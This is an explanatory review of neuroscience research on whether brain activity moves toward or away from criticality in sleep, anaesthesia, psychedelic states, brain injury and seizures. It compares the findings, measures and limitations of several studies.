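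Because the method fits a linear autoregressive model to nonlinear brain activity, Sooter and colleagues tested it on four kinds of simulated data for which they could work out the true distance from criticality, including a network of 1,000 spiking neurons. The estimates followed the true distance well except when activity was extremely bursty, which made d2 too large. This bias could affect the main result. NREM sleep, which came out furthest from criticality, is the most likely of the three states to be affected because its activity alternates between bursts and silence. The researchers partly addressed this concern by simulating activity from each fitted model. The simulated avalanches closely matched the recorded ones, which would be unlikely if the models fit badly.

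They also calculated d2 in a 60-second sliding window to see whether it changed with the animals' state. They predicted the state with 94% accuracy in the mice and 74% in the rats. A classifier given all the weights of the fitted model did better than one given only d2, so the states differ in more than their distance to criticality.

Muscle activity complicates the interpretation. The researchers found that they could predict it from d2 nearly as well as from the full set of weights. To check whether this was only because sleeping animals move less, they shuffled the muscle measurements within each state, which preserves the average difference between waking and sleep but removes any match between d2 and muscle activity within a state. The predictions got worse, so d2 tracks muscle activity even within a single state.

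This may mean that arousal shifts the cortex's distance to criticality from minute to minute, with movement as its visible sign. Or movement and arousal may send a slowly varying signal into the visual cortex, which would make activity there drift, and so lower d2, without changing how strongly the neurons excite one another. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* describes a simulation in which unconnected neurons, all driven by the same one or five slowly changing hidden variables, still showed the power laws that researchers take as signs of criticality. The result for sleep is ambiguous in the same way, because d2 describes a time series and not the mechanism that produced it.

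### Why other recordings give a different order

In *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep*, Priesemann, Valderrama and colleagues (2013) found that slow-wave sleep was closest to criticality, followed by waking and then REM sleep. They studied five people with epilepsy over two nights each, recording field potentials at up to 61 places through electrodes that doctors had implanted deep in the brain to prepare for surgery. They counted an event whenever the signal at one place made an unusually large swing, and defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of events anywhere in the brain.

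Avalanches were largest in slow-wave sleep and smallest in REM sleep, and the order was highly consistent across the ten nights. The researchers also fitted the sizes with a power law that has an adjustable cutoff, α, which is zero for a pure power law. α was 0.006 in the deepest sleep, 0.017 in the next stage, 0.042 in waking and 0.057 in REM sleep, though the gap between waking and REM sleep fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers placed all the states on the subcritical side. Large avalanches could also have meant that slow-wave sleep was supercritical, but a supercritical network should produce an excess of avalanches that involve every recording site, and they found no such excess.

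Gervais, Boucher and colleagues (2023) reviewed 13 studies of sleep in *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states*, and this study was the only one in which NREM sleep brought the brain closer to criticality. Most of the others reported that NREM sleep moved it away. One recorded 23 rats and found that activity had a long memory in waking and REM sleep but not in NREM sleep, the same pattern that Sooter and colleagues found with d2.

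Counting studies on each side doesn't settle much, though, because reviewers have sorted the same papers differently. Sooter and colleagues list the human depth recordings among the studies that found little difference between sleep and waking. They cite *Spontaneous cortical activity is transiently poised close to criticality* (Hahn, Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that sleep is closer to criticality, but that study used anaesthetised cats and one awake monkey and did not record natural sleep. In its recordings, avalanches came nearest to a power law while neurons fired in synchrony, including when the monkey had its eyes closed for long periods.

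Synchrony probably explains much of the conflict. In slow-wave sleep, activity in distant parts of the cortex rises and falls together. In the human recordings, the size of an avalanche depended on how many of about fifty scattered sites were active at about the same time, so slow waves made avalanches larger. Priesemann and colleagues note that their result shows stronger correlation between brain areas in deep sleep whether or not criticality is involved. Sooter and colleagues instead added up the spikes of neurons within one small area and measured how long deviations lasted. A slow wave that switches a whole group of neurons on and off causes a large but brief deviation. Both results could therefore be right, because activity in deep sleep could be more strongly correlated across space but less strongly correlated over time.

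The type of signal adds to the difference. Sooter and colleagues point out that researchers usually filter field potentials to 1–100 Hz. This removes fluctuations that last longer than a second, which are prominent in waking spike data and substantially lower d2.

Avalanche analysis also leaves out silent periods, because an avalanche by definition ends when the spikes stop. *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus* reports that the silent periods of slow-wave sleep disrupt the activity of neural populations, yet avalanches look similar in waking and sleep. Scarpetta, Morisi and colleagues (2023), in *Criticality of neuronal avalanches in human sleep*, likewise found that the sizes and durations of avalanches were stable across sleep stages while their frequency changed. In a study of 29 whole-night recordings, one of those that Gervais and colleagues collected,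 avalanches seemed unchanged in N2 and N3 sleep, but a measure of how long fluctuations stay correlated over time showed a departure from criticality. A study that finds no difference between sleep and waking from avalanches alone may therefore have excluded the part of the recording where they differ.

Measured avalanches also depend on the threshold and the time bin. Field potentials have larger swings in deep sleep, so a fixed threshold would automatically have found larger avalanches there. Priesemann and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the threshold until every recording site had the same event rate in every state. They could not remove the effect of the time bin. Widening it lowered the power-law exponent from about 3.1 to about 1.3, because wider bins merge neighbouring avalanches. An exponent near 1.5 therefore depends partly on the bin, and only comparisons made with the same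 bin are informative.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Measure | Order from closest to furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sooter and colleagues | Spikes in the visual cortex of rats and mice | d2 | Waking, REM, NREM |
| Priesemann and colleagues | Field potentials across the brains of five people | Avalanche size, cutoff and branching | Slow-wave sleep, waking, REM |
| Scarpetta and colleagues | Human sleep | Avalanche size and duration | Little difference |

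Distance to criticality may not simply grow with the depth of sleep. *Model-based machine learning of critical brain dynamics* (2022) trained an artificial neural network on simulated brain activity to tell subcritical from supercritical dynamics, then applied it to recordings from people awake and asleep. The network classed the activity as subcritical overall and N2 sleep as the most subcritical. In the same study, a measure of how the fluctuations scale changed progressively from waking to N2, then returned towards its waking value in N3. If these results hold up, the result of a study that pools all NREM sleep could depend on how much N2 it contains. *Multiscale intracranial EEG dynamics across sleep–wake states* conflicts with this picture, because it found that avalanches departed most from a power law in N3, the deepest stage.

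### Seeing a few neurons out of millions

Every recording also misses nearly all of the neurons, which distorts the estimates and can make a critical network look as if it is not critical. Ribeiro, Copelli and colleagues (2010), in *Spike Avalanches Exhibit Universal Dynamics across the Sleep-Wake Cycle*, recorded spikes from seven rats that slept and woke freely. In waking, slow-wave sleep and REM sleep alike, the avalanche sizes followed a lognormal distribution, which falls off faster at large sizes than the power law expected of a critical network. The researchers then simulated a network set close to its critical point. When they included every simulated neuron, the avalanche sizes followed a power law. When they included only about 4% of the neurons, in an arrangement like that of the electrodes, the sizes followed a lognormal much like the rats'.

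Ribeiro and colleagues took the similarity of the curves as evidence that the same dynamics govern all three states, but only 22% of the pairs of states they compared counted as equivalent under a strict statistical test. They relied on graphs to argue that the remaining differences were small. Undersampling may also have blurred real differences, as Priesemann and colleagues suggest it did in earlier studies that found none. Gervais and colleagues correctly cite the rat study as evidence that slow-wave sleep deviates from a power law, but waking deviated in the same way.

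Researchers can limit the problem by using the same number of electrodes from each patient. In the multiscale study, patients with few electrodes often showed no power law, so the researchers dropped anyone with fewer than 16 and used exactly 16 from everyone else. This makes the patients comparable but does not show what the whole network is doing.

Wilting and Priesemann found a way to estimate the branching ratio m when most neurons are unrecorded. The usual method estimates m from how strongly the activity in one time step predicts the activity in the next. If most neurons are unrecorded, so are most of the spikes that a recorded spike triggers, and the method greatly underestimates m. In a simulated network of 10,000 neurons with a true m of 0.98, it gave 0.21 from 50 neurons and 0.002 from one.

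Their solution uses the way the link weakens over time. Recording only part of a network multiplies the link by a constant b that is the same for every delay, so after k steps the link is b × mᵏ. In the simulation with 50 neurons, b is about 0.214, so the link is 0.210 after one step, 0.206 after two and 0.078 after fifty. Each additional step multiplies the link by m, which is 0.98 here, so m can be calculated from the rate of decline without knowing b.

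This also explains why d2 and m can place the same brain at different distances from criticality. The branching ratio m describes how slowly the network's shared activity fades, while d2 describes the whole recorded series, including the irregular firing of individual neurons, which b removes from the calculation of m. With one lag, the 50 simulated neurons would have a d2 of 0.36 bits per step, fifty times the 0.0072 of the full network. Using more lags can capture the slow decline, but d2 still depends on the number of recorded neurons. Sooter and colleagues note that d2 can vary more than tenfold among systems with the same longest timescale. Their comparison of waking with sleep is more reliable than any single value because it uses the same animals, neurons and settings. A change in firing rate between states would still alter how much of the network's activity shows up in the recording,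 so it helps that they also calculated d2 for random spikes at matching rates.

### A cortex slightly below the critical point

Wilting and Priesemann applied their method to the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task, the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, and the hippocampus, a deeper structure involved in memory, of rats looking for food. With time steps of 4 milliseconds, m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.98. Activity in these networks therefore fades over roughly a tenth of a second to two seconds.

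They built three simulated networks for each recording, matching its firing rate and number of visible neurons, to argue that this state is distinct from criticality and not a critical state measured imprecisely. One network had m = 0, so its neurons fired independently. The others had the measured m and m = 0.9999. The network with the measured m generally reproduced the recordings best. The three networks also need very different amounts of outside input to fire at the same rate. To match the cat recording, a network of 10,000 neurons needs 290 input spikes per step at m = 0, 5.8 at m = 0.98 and 0.029 at m = 0.9999. At m = 0.98, about one spike in fifty comes from outside, and the network's own activity triggers the rest.

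The same simulations help explain a long dispute between neuroscientists who held that cortical neurons fire almost independently and others who held that the cortex is critical. The first group mostly studied single neurons. Wilting and Priesemann showed that the intervals between one neuron's spikes look nearly the same whether m is 0 or 0.98, so evidence from single neurons could not have distinguished the two positions.

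Their estimate of m assumes that input from elsewhere in the brain is steady. If that input drifts up and down, activity will seem to fade more slowly than it really does, and m will come out too high. Movement creates the same problem for d2. The researchers give several reasons to think that drifting input did not bias their estimate. The cats received no visual stimulus during the recording. When the researchers cut a five-minute cat recording into 59 short pieces, m varied between pieces no more than it did in a simulated network with a constant m. The link between time steps also declined as the formula requires in 14 of the 21 recordings they tested, but the simple branching model did not fit the other seven.

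The human depth recordings also indicate a slightly subcritical brain. Priesemann and colleagues compared the recorded avalanches with those of a simulated network whose connection strength they could adjust. Reducing the strength by 0.2% changed the simulated avalanches by about 5%, roughly as much as the recorded avalanches differed between sleep and waking. They suggest that the brain keeps a safety margin below the critical point in every state and shifts only slightly within that margin between states.

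Shifts that small would be easy to miss. The branching ratios that Wilting and Priesemann measured differ by up to 3.5% between recordings, many times the change in coupling that might separate sleep from waking in one person. Their figure of 0.98 comes from waking monkeys and rats and anaesthetised cats. None of the recordings came from natural sleep, so they can't show whether the cortex moves closer to criticality or further from it when an animal falls asleep.

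## What anaesthesia and other losses of consciousness do to the distance

Anaesthesia allows a cleaner comparison than sleep because researchers choose the timing and dose and can record the same brain with and without the drug. Most groups that have made this comparison report that brain activity moves away from criticality around the time a person or animal stops responding. They disagree about which side of the boundary it moves to, in one case for the same monkeys.

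### A test for chaos that needs one recording

In *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022) asked whether the slow electrical activity of the cortex stays near the edge of chaos in waking and leaves it when consciousness is lost. They could not measure the largest Lyapunov exponent directly, because that would require starting the same brain twice from almost identical states. Instead they used Gottwald and Melbourne's 0–1 test for chaos, which needs only one recording.

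The test turns the recording into a walk across a flat surface. At each step the walker turns by a fixed angle and then moves forward by the next value in the recording, or backwards if the value is negative. If every value is 1 and the angle is 90 degrees, the walker goes round a square and returns to the start every four steps. Any recording that repeats itself keeps the walker within a limited area, except at a few angles, so researchers try many angles. A chaotic recording never settles into a pattern, and the walker's average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it is about four times as large after 400 steps as after 100. The test's result, K, measures how closely the squared distance follows this steady growth. K is near 0 for periodic activity and near 1 for chaotic activity.

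Pure noise also makes the walker wander, so a high K indicates chaos only if the recording comes from a mostly deterministic process, one whose present state largely determines what happens next. Toker and colleagues compared the recordings with randomised versions of them and concluded that most met this condition and that the amount of randomness did not differ between brain states. They applied the test only to the slowest rhythm in each recording, after removing everything above a cut-off that averaged 3.3 Hz.

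Toker and colleagues tested K on simulated brain signals, for which they could estimate the true Lyapunov exponent. They used a mean-field model, which describes the average activity of large populations of neurons rather than single cells. The model came from Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh, who had already proposed in *Chaotic dynamics underpins the slow oscillation of general anesthesia and nonREM sleep* (2012) that the slow waves of anaesthesia are chaotic waves that sweep across the cortex. Toker and colleagues simulated waking, anaesthesia and seizures, along with 773 other settings of the model. K correlated with the true exponent at 0.84, which leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained. In the model, waking activity was weakly chaotic, anaesthesia was strongly chaotic, and generalised seizures, which involve the whole cortex, were periodic.

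### Anaesthesia, seizures and psychedelics

The researchers then applied the test to electrical and magnetic recordings from people and macaques. They also measured Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is roughly the length of a recording after compression. A monotonous signal compresses well, so it scores low.

Two years later, in *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, Toker, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with electrodes in both the cortex and the thalamus, a deep structure that relays signals to the cortex and between its areas. They recorded patients with essential tremor, ordinary rats, rats with inherited epilepsy, and mice. Instead of complexity, they measured how much information passed between the two structures. The table gives the direction of change for both studies. Propofol is a common anaesthetic that strengthens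 inhibition, and 5-MeO-DMT is a psychedelic, like LSD.

| Year | State | Recorded in | Slow activity compared with waking | Information compared with waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Propofol, alone or with sevoflurane | 3 epilepsy patients, 2 macaques | More chaotic | Complexity lower |
| 2022 | Generalised seizure | 3 epilepsy patients | Less chaotic | Complexity lower |
| 2022 | LSD | 16 people | Slightly less chaotic | Complexity higher |
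| 2024 | Propofol | 10 tremor patients | More chaotic, p = 0.065 | Transfer lower |
| 2024 | Propofol | 9 rats | More chaotic, p = 0.002 | Transfer lower |
| 2024 | Generalised seizure | 7 epileptic rats | Less chaotic, p = 0.0078 | Transfer lower |
| 2024 | 5-MeO-DMT | 5 mice | Less chaotic, p = 0.0312 | Higher from cortex to thalamus only |

Each p-value is the chance of getting a result this one-sided if the state made no difference. For nine rats, the smallest value the test can give is 0.002, which occurs only when every rat changes in the same direction. The seven epileptic rats and the five mice likewise all changed in the same direction, giving the smallest p-values possible for groups of those sizes. The ten patients were less consistent, and their result does not reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The case that propofol makes slow activity in people more chaotic still depends heavily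 on the three epilepsy patients from 2022.

In the 2022 recordings, complexity was highest at intermediate levels of chaos and fell on both sides. A statistical test confirmed this inverted U for two of the three versions of the complexity measure. The researchers expected this pattern if waking lies near the edge of chaos, with anaesthesia and seizures on opposite sides of it.

LSD made waking activity less chaotic and more complex. Toker and colleagues infer that waking activity lies slightly on the chaotic side of the edge and that LSD moves it back towards the edge. If waking activity were on the periodic side, making it less chaotic should have moved it further from the edge and lowered its complexity. People whose activity became less chaotic by a larger amount tended to rate the experience as more intense, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers call for replication because K is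 more variable near the critical point and sensitive to how they prepare the data. In their simulations, some activity on the periodic side was just as complex.

The 2024 study's results on information transfer also call for caution, because they depend on the measure used. In waking, slow activity (about 1–13 Hz) in either structure carried information that appeared in the fast activity (52–104 Hz) of the other. Propofol and seizures weakened this exchange in both directions. A more common measure of transfer, which does not separate frequencies, fell under propofol in the patients but rose under propofol in the rats and during seizures. The researchers found the slow-to-fast exchange by searching all pairs of frequency bands in half of their waking data, then confirmed it in the other half. The exchange is therefore probably real, but the claim that communication fails away from the edge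 of chaos holds only for this slow-to-fast exchange.

### Where the edge lies on the scale

K ranks recordings from periodic to chaotic, but it does not measure their distance from criticality, because the critical point could lie at any value of K between 0 and 1. Toker and colleagues therefore defined a score, c, that equals 1 when K has a chosen value α and falls linearly to 0 as K approaches 0 or 1.

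The choice of α can change which recording comes out nearest to the edge. For three made-up recordings with K values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.95, an α of 0.85 gives scores of 0.35, 0.94 and 0.33, so the second is nearest. An α of 0.5 gives scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so the first is nearest.

Toker and colleagues tried 19 values of α on 12 patients and animals recorded both conscious and unconscious. Conscious states scored significantly higher for α between 0.65 and 0.85, but only 0.85 remained significant (p = 0.016) after a strict correction for the number of values tried. The researchers thus located the edge partly by looking for the value that best separated conscious from unconscious recordings, so the separation is rather weak evidence that the edge is really there. The evidence would be stronger if they had fixed α in advance from other data and that value had again separated the two states.

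### The same monkeys with the opposite result

Solovey and colleagues had already reported that propofol makes macaque cortical activity more stable. Two of their four data sets came from the two macaques in which Toker and colleagues found more chaos.

In *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics*, Alonso, Solovey and colleagues (2019) used the same approach as Solovey's earlier report. They analysed 16 sessions with four macaques, each with 128 electrodes on the cortex. The animals received ketamine with medetomidine, a sedative, in 12 sessions and propofol in the other four. For every half-second of recording, they fitted a linear model that predicts the signal at each electrode one millisecond ahead from the current signals at all 128. As in a reservoir, each eigenvalue of the weight matrix determines how long one pattern of activity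 persists, and a pattern with an eigenvalue of size 1 neither fades nor grows.

In waking animals, many patterns were close to that boundary, but under both drugs they faded faster. By this measure, anaesthesia moves the cortex to the side where disturbances die out, the opposite of what Toker and colleagues found.

Toker and colleagues attribute the conflict to the meaning of "stable". In the linear model, stability means only that activity will not grow without limit, and the model treats everything it fails to predict as random noise. Chaotic activity also stays within limits, so a signal that is stable in the linear model can also be chaotic in their sense.

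The filters may matter as much. Alonso and colleagues removed everything below 5 Hz before fitting the model, whereas Toker and colleagues removed nearly everything above 3.3 Hz in a typical channel, so the two groups studied almost separate parts of the signal. Under propofol, slow waves could become more erratic while faster activity dies away sooner. Both results would then be correct for their own frequency band, but they would not amount to a single movement towards or away from "criticality".

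The linear measure also responds to things other than consciousness. In the session that Alonso and colleagues plot for each drug, it shifted when the experimenters blindfolded the awake animal, long before they gave the animal any drug.

### Shorter memory in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which are much slower than electrical signals, but it covers the whole brain. In *Large-scale signatures of unconsciousness are consistent with a departure from critical dynamics* (2015), Tagliazucchi, Chialvo and colleagues scanned 20 volunteers awake, lightly sedated with propofol, unresponsive on propofol, and after recovery. They excluded eight who had moved their heads too much and analysed the other 12.

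They looked for two signs of a departure from criticality, of which the main one was a loss of the long memory that critical slowing down gives a signal. The researchers measured this memory with the Hurst exponent, H. They added up a signal's deviations from its mean, cut the running total into windows and measured how much it fluctuated within them. Doubling the window multiplies the fluctuation by 2 to the power H. For a signal without memory, H is 0.5 and the factor is 1.41. At 0.65, a value that the grey matter of the awake brain generally exceeded, the factor is 1.57. When the volunteers stopped responding, H fell in the thalamus and in several frontal areas. (The windows ran only from 10 to 30 successive scans, so "long-range" correlations, the usual term, is a generous one here.)

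The other sign, in unresponsive volunteers, was a poorer match between the brain's functional connections and its anatomy. Areas are functionally connected when their activity rises and falls together, and in waking these connections partly follow the nerve fibres between areas. The match was poorest in the volunteers whose signals had lost the most memory. The unresponsive volunteers' brains also moved through a smaller variety of connection patterns.

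Secondary accounts have muddled this result. Gervais and colleagues list what appears to be the same study, with 20 volunteers on propofol, as showing a stronger relation between function and anatomy. A separate experiment did find that momentary connection patterns resembled the anatomy more often in anaesthetised monkeys. Tagliazucchi and colleagues reply that they compared anatomy with functional connections averaged over the whole scan, and found a weaker relation only in frontal areas and the thalamus.

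The direction of the departure is even easier to get wrong. The researchers interpreted their data with a model in which each brain area becomes active when the input from its active neighbours exceeds a threshold T. Activity dies out when T is above a critical value of about 0.05 and sustains itself when T is below it. The researchers call the regime above this value "super-critical" because T is larger there, but in the terms used for spreading activity it is subcritical.

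The scans also don't show which side of the critical threshold the brain moved to. In the model, the response to a sudden disturbance lasted longest near the threshold and was shorter on both sides, so a shorter memory could result from a move in either direction. Tagliazucchi and colleagues mostly compare unconsciousness with the side where activity dies out. But they also suggest that propofol might make activity spread too easily, until so many areas are recovering at once that a new disturbance cannot travel. They cite the increase in fast electrical activity under propofol as a possible sign of this.

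The model connects these scans with experiments in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the response. The response is long and widespread in waking people, but brief and limited to the area near the stimulation in unconscious people. Alonso and colleagues credit Massimini's group with showing that the response becomes less complex in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. These experiments directly measure how long the effect of a disturbance lasts, which recordings of spontaneous activity can only suggest.

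Tagliazucchi and colleagues argue that their results follow the loss of responsiveness and not the amount of drug, because they saw no significant change under light sedation. This argument is weak because a study of 12 people could easily have missed a modest effect, and the unresponsive volunteers had also received more propofol. One measure of slow activity was still lower after the volunteers were awake again.

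### Why ketamine matters

Nearly all these experiments treat an unresponsive subject as unconscious. This is risky because people on ketamine can appear indifferent to touch and sound, yet many later report dream-like states, hallucinations or the feeling of having left their bodies. If criticality is tied to experience, ketamine should leave the brain closer to its waking state than propofol does. If it is tied to responsiveness, the two drugs should affect it similarly.

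Varley, Sporns and colleagues (2020) compared propofol and ketamine in one macaque, using public recordings from 128 electrodes on its left hemisphere, in *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*. They had two ten-minute recordings under each drug and four from waking. The experimenters had judged the animal unconscious when it no longer reacted to a touch on its paws or a cotton swab on its nose.

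Propofol made avalanches much smaller and shorter and greatly reduced the complexity of the activity. Under ketamine, avalanches stayed more like those of waking, with no comparable loss of complexity.

A stricter test separated the drugs less clearly. In a critical system, the exponents of the avalanche size and duration distributions must agree with how average size grows with duration. For a critical branching process, with exponents of 1.5 and 2, avalanches that last twice as long should be four times as large on average. Another sign of criticality is that avalanches of different durations have the same shape after rescaling. Varley and colleagues found some of these signs in all three states, including propofol, even though propofol drastically changed the scale of the avalanches.

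The comparison is suggestive, but it comes from one monkey, because the second animal's recordings contained too many artefacts. The monkey could not report whether it dreamed, so the researchers relied on what people say after ketamine, mostly at doses below those for full anaesthesia. Alonso and colleagues, however, found that ketamine with medetomidine made macaque activity more stable, just as propofol did. The medetomidine could explain the discrepancy, or the two measures may respond to different things.

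Human recordings do not settle the matter either. Gervais and colleagues describe a study that used the pair correlation function. This function measures how much a network's synchrony fluctuates, and it peaks at the boundary where the network's parts begin to oscillate together. It fell in 18 people under isoflurane, another anaesthetic, and in 26 under ketamine. It also fell in 15 people who were having a psychedelic experience on a dose of ketamine too low to anaesthetise them. By this measure, a brain can move away from criticality while the person is awake and having unusually vivid experiences.

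### Brain injury and seizures

Anaesthetised volunteers are healthy people made unconscious by a drug. Patients who lose consciousness after a brain injury offer a comparison, ideally without any drug. In 2022, Toker and colleagues followed four such patients using scalp electrodes. They counted patients as conscious if they could answer questions or move with a clear purpose. The score c rose in all four as they recovered.

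The direction of the change was less uniform. In three patients, slow activity was more chaotic during unconsciousness, as under propofol, and in the fourth it was less chaotic, as in a seizure. This fits the idea that a brain can lose consciousness by moving away from the edge of chaos in either direction, though with four patients the difference could also be chance. The patients sometimes received painkillers and anaesthetics on the days of the recordings, and the researchers could not find out exactly when, so drugs may have caused some of the change.

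Gervais and colleagues found five other studies of people with disorders of consciousness, all of which reported some departure from healthy activity. The largest compared 171 patients with 12 healthy people and found a different distribution of avalanches in the patients. But 70 of the 171 were in a minimally conscious state, showing some reproducible signs of awareness, and 24 were already emerging from it. Most of the other studies also mixed minimally conscious and unresponsive people. A difference between such a group and healthy volunteers could come from the injury as easily as from the loss of consciousness, so it is better to compare the same patient before and after recovery, as Toker and colleagues did.

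Descriptions of seizures seem to contradict each other because they concern two different boundaries. According to Gervais and colleagues, researchers who recorded during seizures agree that the brain is supercritical. Toker and colleagues found periodic activity, which is on the ordered side of the edge of chaos. In a seizure, activity spreads too easily, which makes the network supercritical in the sense of avalanches, but the resulting rhythm is so regular that a small disturbance hardly alters it. Toker and colleagues' simulated seizure of 2024 has both properties, since cortical firing rises steeply (although more than it does in real epileptic rats) and small differences between runs fade.

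### A departure without an agreed direction

The scoping review by Gervais and colleagues covers 49 studies of altered states, 18 of them on anaesthesia. Their search ended on 7 February 2022, three days before Toker and colleagues published their first study. Most of the 18 reported a departure from criticality under anaesthesia, but their summaries rarely give the direction. Only two explicitly describe anaesthetised activity as subcritical or supercritical. Researchers who scanned five monkeys with fMRI called it supercritical, and researchers who imaged the cortex of rats found that it could be either. Two other studies, including one by Solovey's group, reported greater stability.

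Anaesthetics do not always move the brain away from criticality. In seven volunteers under light propofol sedation, the pattern of connections had the same statistics as in waking. Contrary to the usual finding, activity in 12 rats given desflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic, followed the power law expected at criticality under deep anaesthesia and began to deviate from it as the animals woke.

The direction is missing partly because of the measures used. Of the 49 studies, 21 analysed avalanches and 13 used long-range temporal correlations. A departure from a power law or a loss of temporal correlation can happen on either side of a critical point.

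The results on temporal correlations conflict in other ways too:

- In four monkeys under various anaesthetics, the correlations fell, and they fell furthest in the areas where they had been strongest in waking.
- In 16 people given propofol, they rose briefly around the moment when the volunteers stopped responding. A small further increase in the drug then made them collapse.
- In three people with epilepsy, they increased during seizures, and the researchers interpreted the increase as a supercritical state.
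- In eight experienced meditators, they dropped strongly during meditation compared with resting with closed eyes.

These correlations are hard to treat as a gauge of consciousness, because seizures strengthened them and meditation weakened them, even though the meditators remained fully conscious. Comparing only one waking recording with one from deep anaesthesia would also miss the brief rise under propofol.

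The 18 studies also amount to fewer than 18 independent tests. Solovey's group and Varley and colleagues used macaque recordings from the same public collection. Several of the experiments had three animals or fewer.

Psychedelics have been studied even less. Gervais and colleagues found two groups that had scanned people on LSD, one of which also tested psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms. Both groups reported a shift towards criticality, which agrees with Toker and colleagues on LSD, but they again used different measures. One analysed how the power of different patterns across the brain is distributed, and the other analysed how fractal the activity is. Psilocybin had no significant effect in the time signals.

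### What a drug-induced shift can establish

When an anaesthetist gives propofol and the distance to criticality changes, the change is a displacement. The experiment shows that the distance depends on the drug and tends to change at around the same dose as responsiveness. It is harder to determine whether the change in distance causes the loss of consciousness, because the drug has many other effects.

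In 2022, Toker and colleagues simulated anaesthesia by strengthening inhibition and weakening the direct electrical contacts between inhibitory neurons. Firing rates, rhythms and the exchange between cortex and thalamus also change under propofol, and any of these changes might disrupt consciousness even if criticality played no part.

Comparing drugs can rule out some of these alternatives. Propofol and 5-MeO-DMT both strengthened slow activity and weakened activity above 80 Hz in the cortex and thalamus, but propofol made slow activity more chaotic and 5-MeO-DMT made it less chaotic. The change in chaos therefore does not simply follow from the change in rhythms. Such comparisons cannot completely isolate criticality, though, because no known drug changes only the distance.

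A brain returns roughly to its earlier distance from criticality as the drug wears off, but this is weak evidence of regulation, because a network without any feedback would do the same once the experimenter restored its settings. It would be much stronger evidence if the brain moved back towards its usual distance while the drug was still acting at full strength.

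## How the brain changes and restores its distance to criticality

The clearest case of regulation comes from rats with one eye closed. Activity in their visual cortex lost its signs of criticality and regained them within two days, although the eye stayed closed. The cortex can also move towards or away from criticality within seconds. Some neuroscientists think these movements all serve to bring the brain back to the critical point, while others think different tasks call for different distances from it.

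Each mechanism that changes a whole network's distance to criticality responds to something more local than that distance, which no neuron can sense. The distance changes as a consequence, much as a sandpile reaches its critical slope without anything measuring the slope.

| Mechanism | Typical time | What it responds to | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term synaptic depression | Milliseconds to seconds | Recent spikes at one synapse | The strength of that synapse |
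| Neuromodulators | A few hundred milliseconds to minutes | Activity in arousal centres deep in the brain | The gain of many neurons at once |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | Minutes to hours | The order and spacing of spikes in two connected neurons | The strength of the synapse between them |
| Synaptic scaling | Hours to days | A neuron's average firing rate | All of that neuron's excitatory synapses together |

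Gain here means how steeply a neuron's firing rate rises as its input rises.

### Retuning within seconds

Wilting and colleagues argue that no single distance from criticality suits every task, using a predator as an example. While waiting for prey, it needs to notice the slightest movement anywhere, so its visual cortex should amplify weak input from the whole visual field. Once the prey is in full view, the predator needs to follow that one animal and ignore the rest, so only the neurons that respond to the prey should amplify their input. In the other neurons, the effect of input should fade. A separate circuit for each task would take up a lot of space and energy, so they propose that one circuit adapts to different tasks by changing its branching ratio m.

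Wilting and colleagues think that the brain often doesn't need to cross the critical point to switch states, whereas other researchers have described the switch as a phase transition in which it does. Raising m from 0.94 to 0.99 strengthens the coupling between neurons by about 5%, which lengthens the time constant from 65 to 398 ms while the network stays subcritical. The network returns quickly when m drops back to 0.94, because leftover activity then fades with the shorter time constant.

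The branching model also predicts that, with steady input, the same shift would make neurons fire six times as often, because average activity is h/(1−m), where h is the number of spikes that arrive from outside in each step. A change that large would be obvious in a recording, so either real shifts are much smaller or the input drops at the same time.

Neuromodulators are the most obvious candidates for changes this fast. Small groups of cells deep in the brain release chemicals such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine over wide areas of the cortex, and they release more when an animal is alert. Wilting and colleagues also list attention and disinhibition, in which some inhibitory neurons silence others, leaving excitatory cells less inhibited. All of these change how neurons respond, but it is harder to show that they change the distance to criticality, because researchers have to measure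 that distance while these mechanisms are acting.

There is better evidence that the balance of excitation and inhibition affects the distance to criticality. *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality* (Gautam, Hoang and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings of spikes from the area of cortex that handles touch, made while researchers moved the whiskers of anaesthetised rats. Manipulating inhibition moved the cortex along a continuum from weakly correlated activity with small fluctuations to strongly correlated activity with large ones. The cortex's response varied over the widest range of whisker movements in a state between these extremes, which the researchers identify with criticality. The experimenters caused these displacements, but the cortex also often shifted along the same continuum without any manipulation.

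Hahn and colleagues followed these shifts second by second. They cut their cat and monkey recordings, all made in the dark, into one-second pieces and grouped the pieces by the rhythms in the local field potential, which gave five states in the cats and four in the monkey. Avalanche sizes came nearest to a power law in the synchronised states, but even there a lognormal curve fitted better. The animals spent most of their time in a single state (58% in the cats, 75% in the monkey), and the recordings as a whole looked like the desynchronised states, which were subcritical.

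The approaches to criticality were therefore brief. They probably came from inside the brain, since the cats stayed under anaesthesia and had nothing to look at, but the recordings don't show what caused them. The distance to criticality could have drifted without any feedback.

### Adapting to a stimulus

Sensory input can push the cortex away from criticality, and the cortex can return while the input continues. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports this in a turtle's brain with one eye still attached. The researchers kept the eye in darkness, then suddenly projected a movie onto its retina while recording from the part of the cortex that receives visual input through the thalamus. The cortex first responded with a short period of intense activity that was far from critical, then settled into a steady state near criticality as the movie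 continued.

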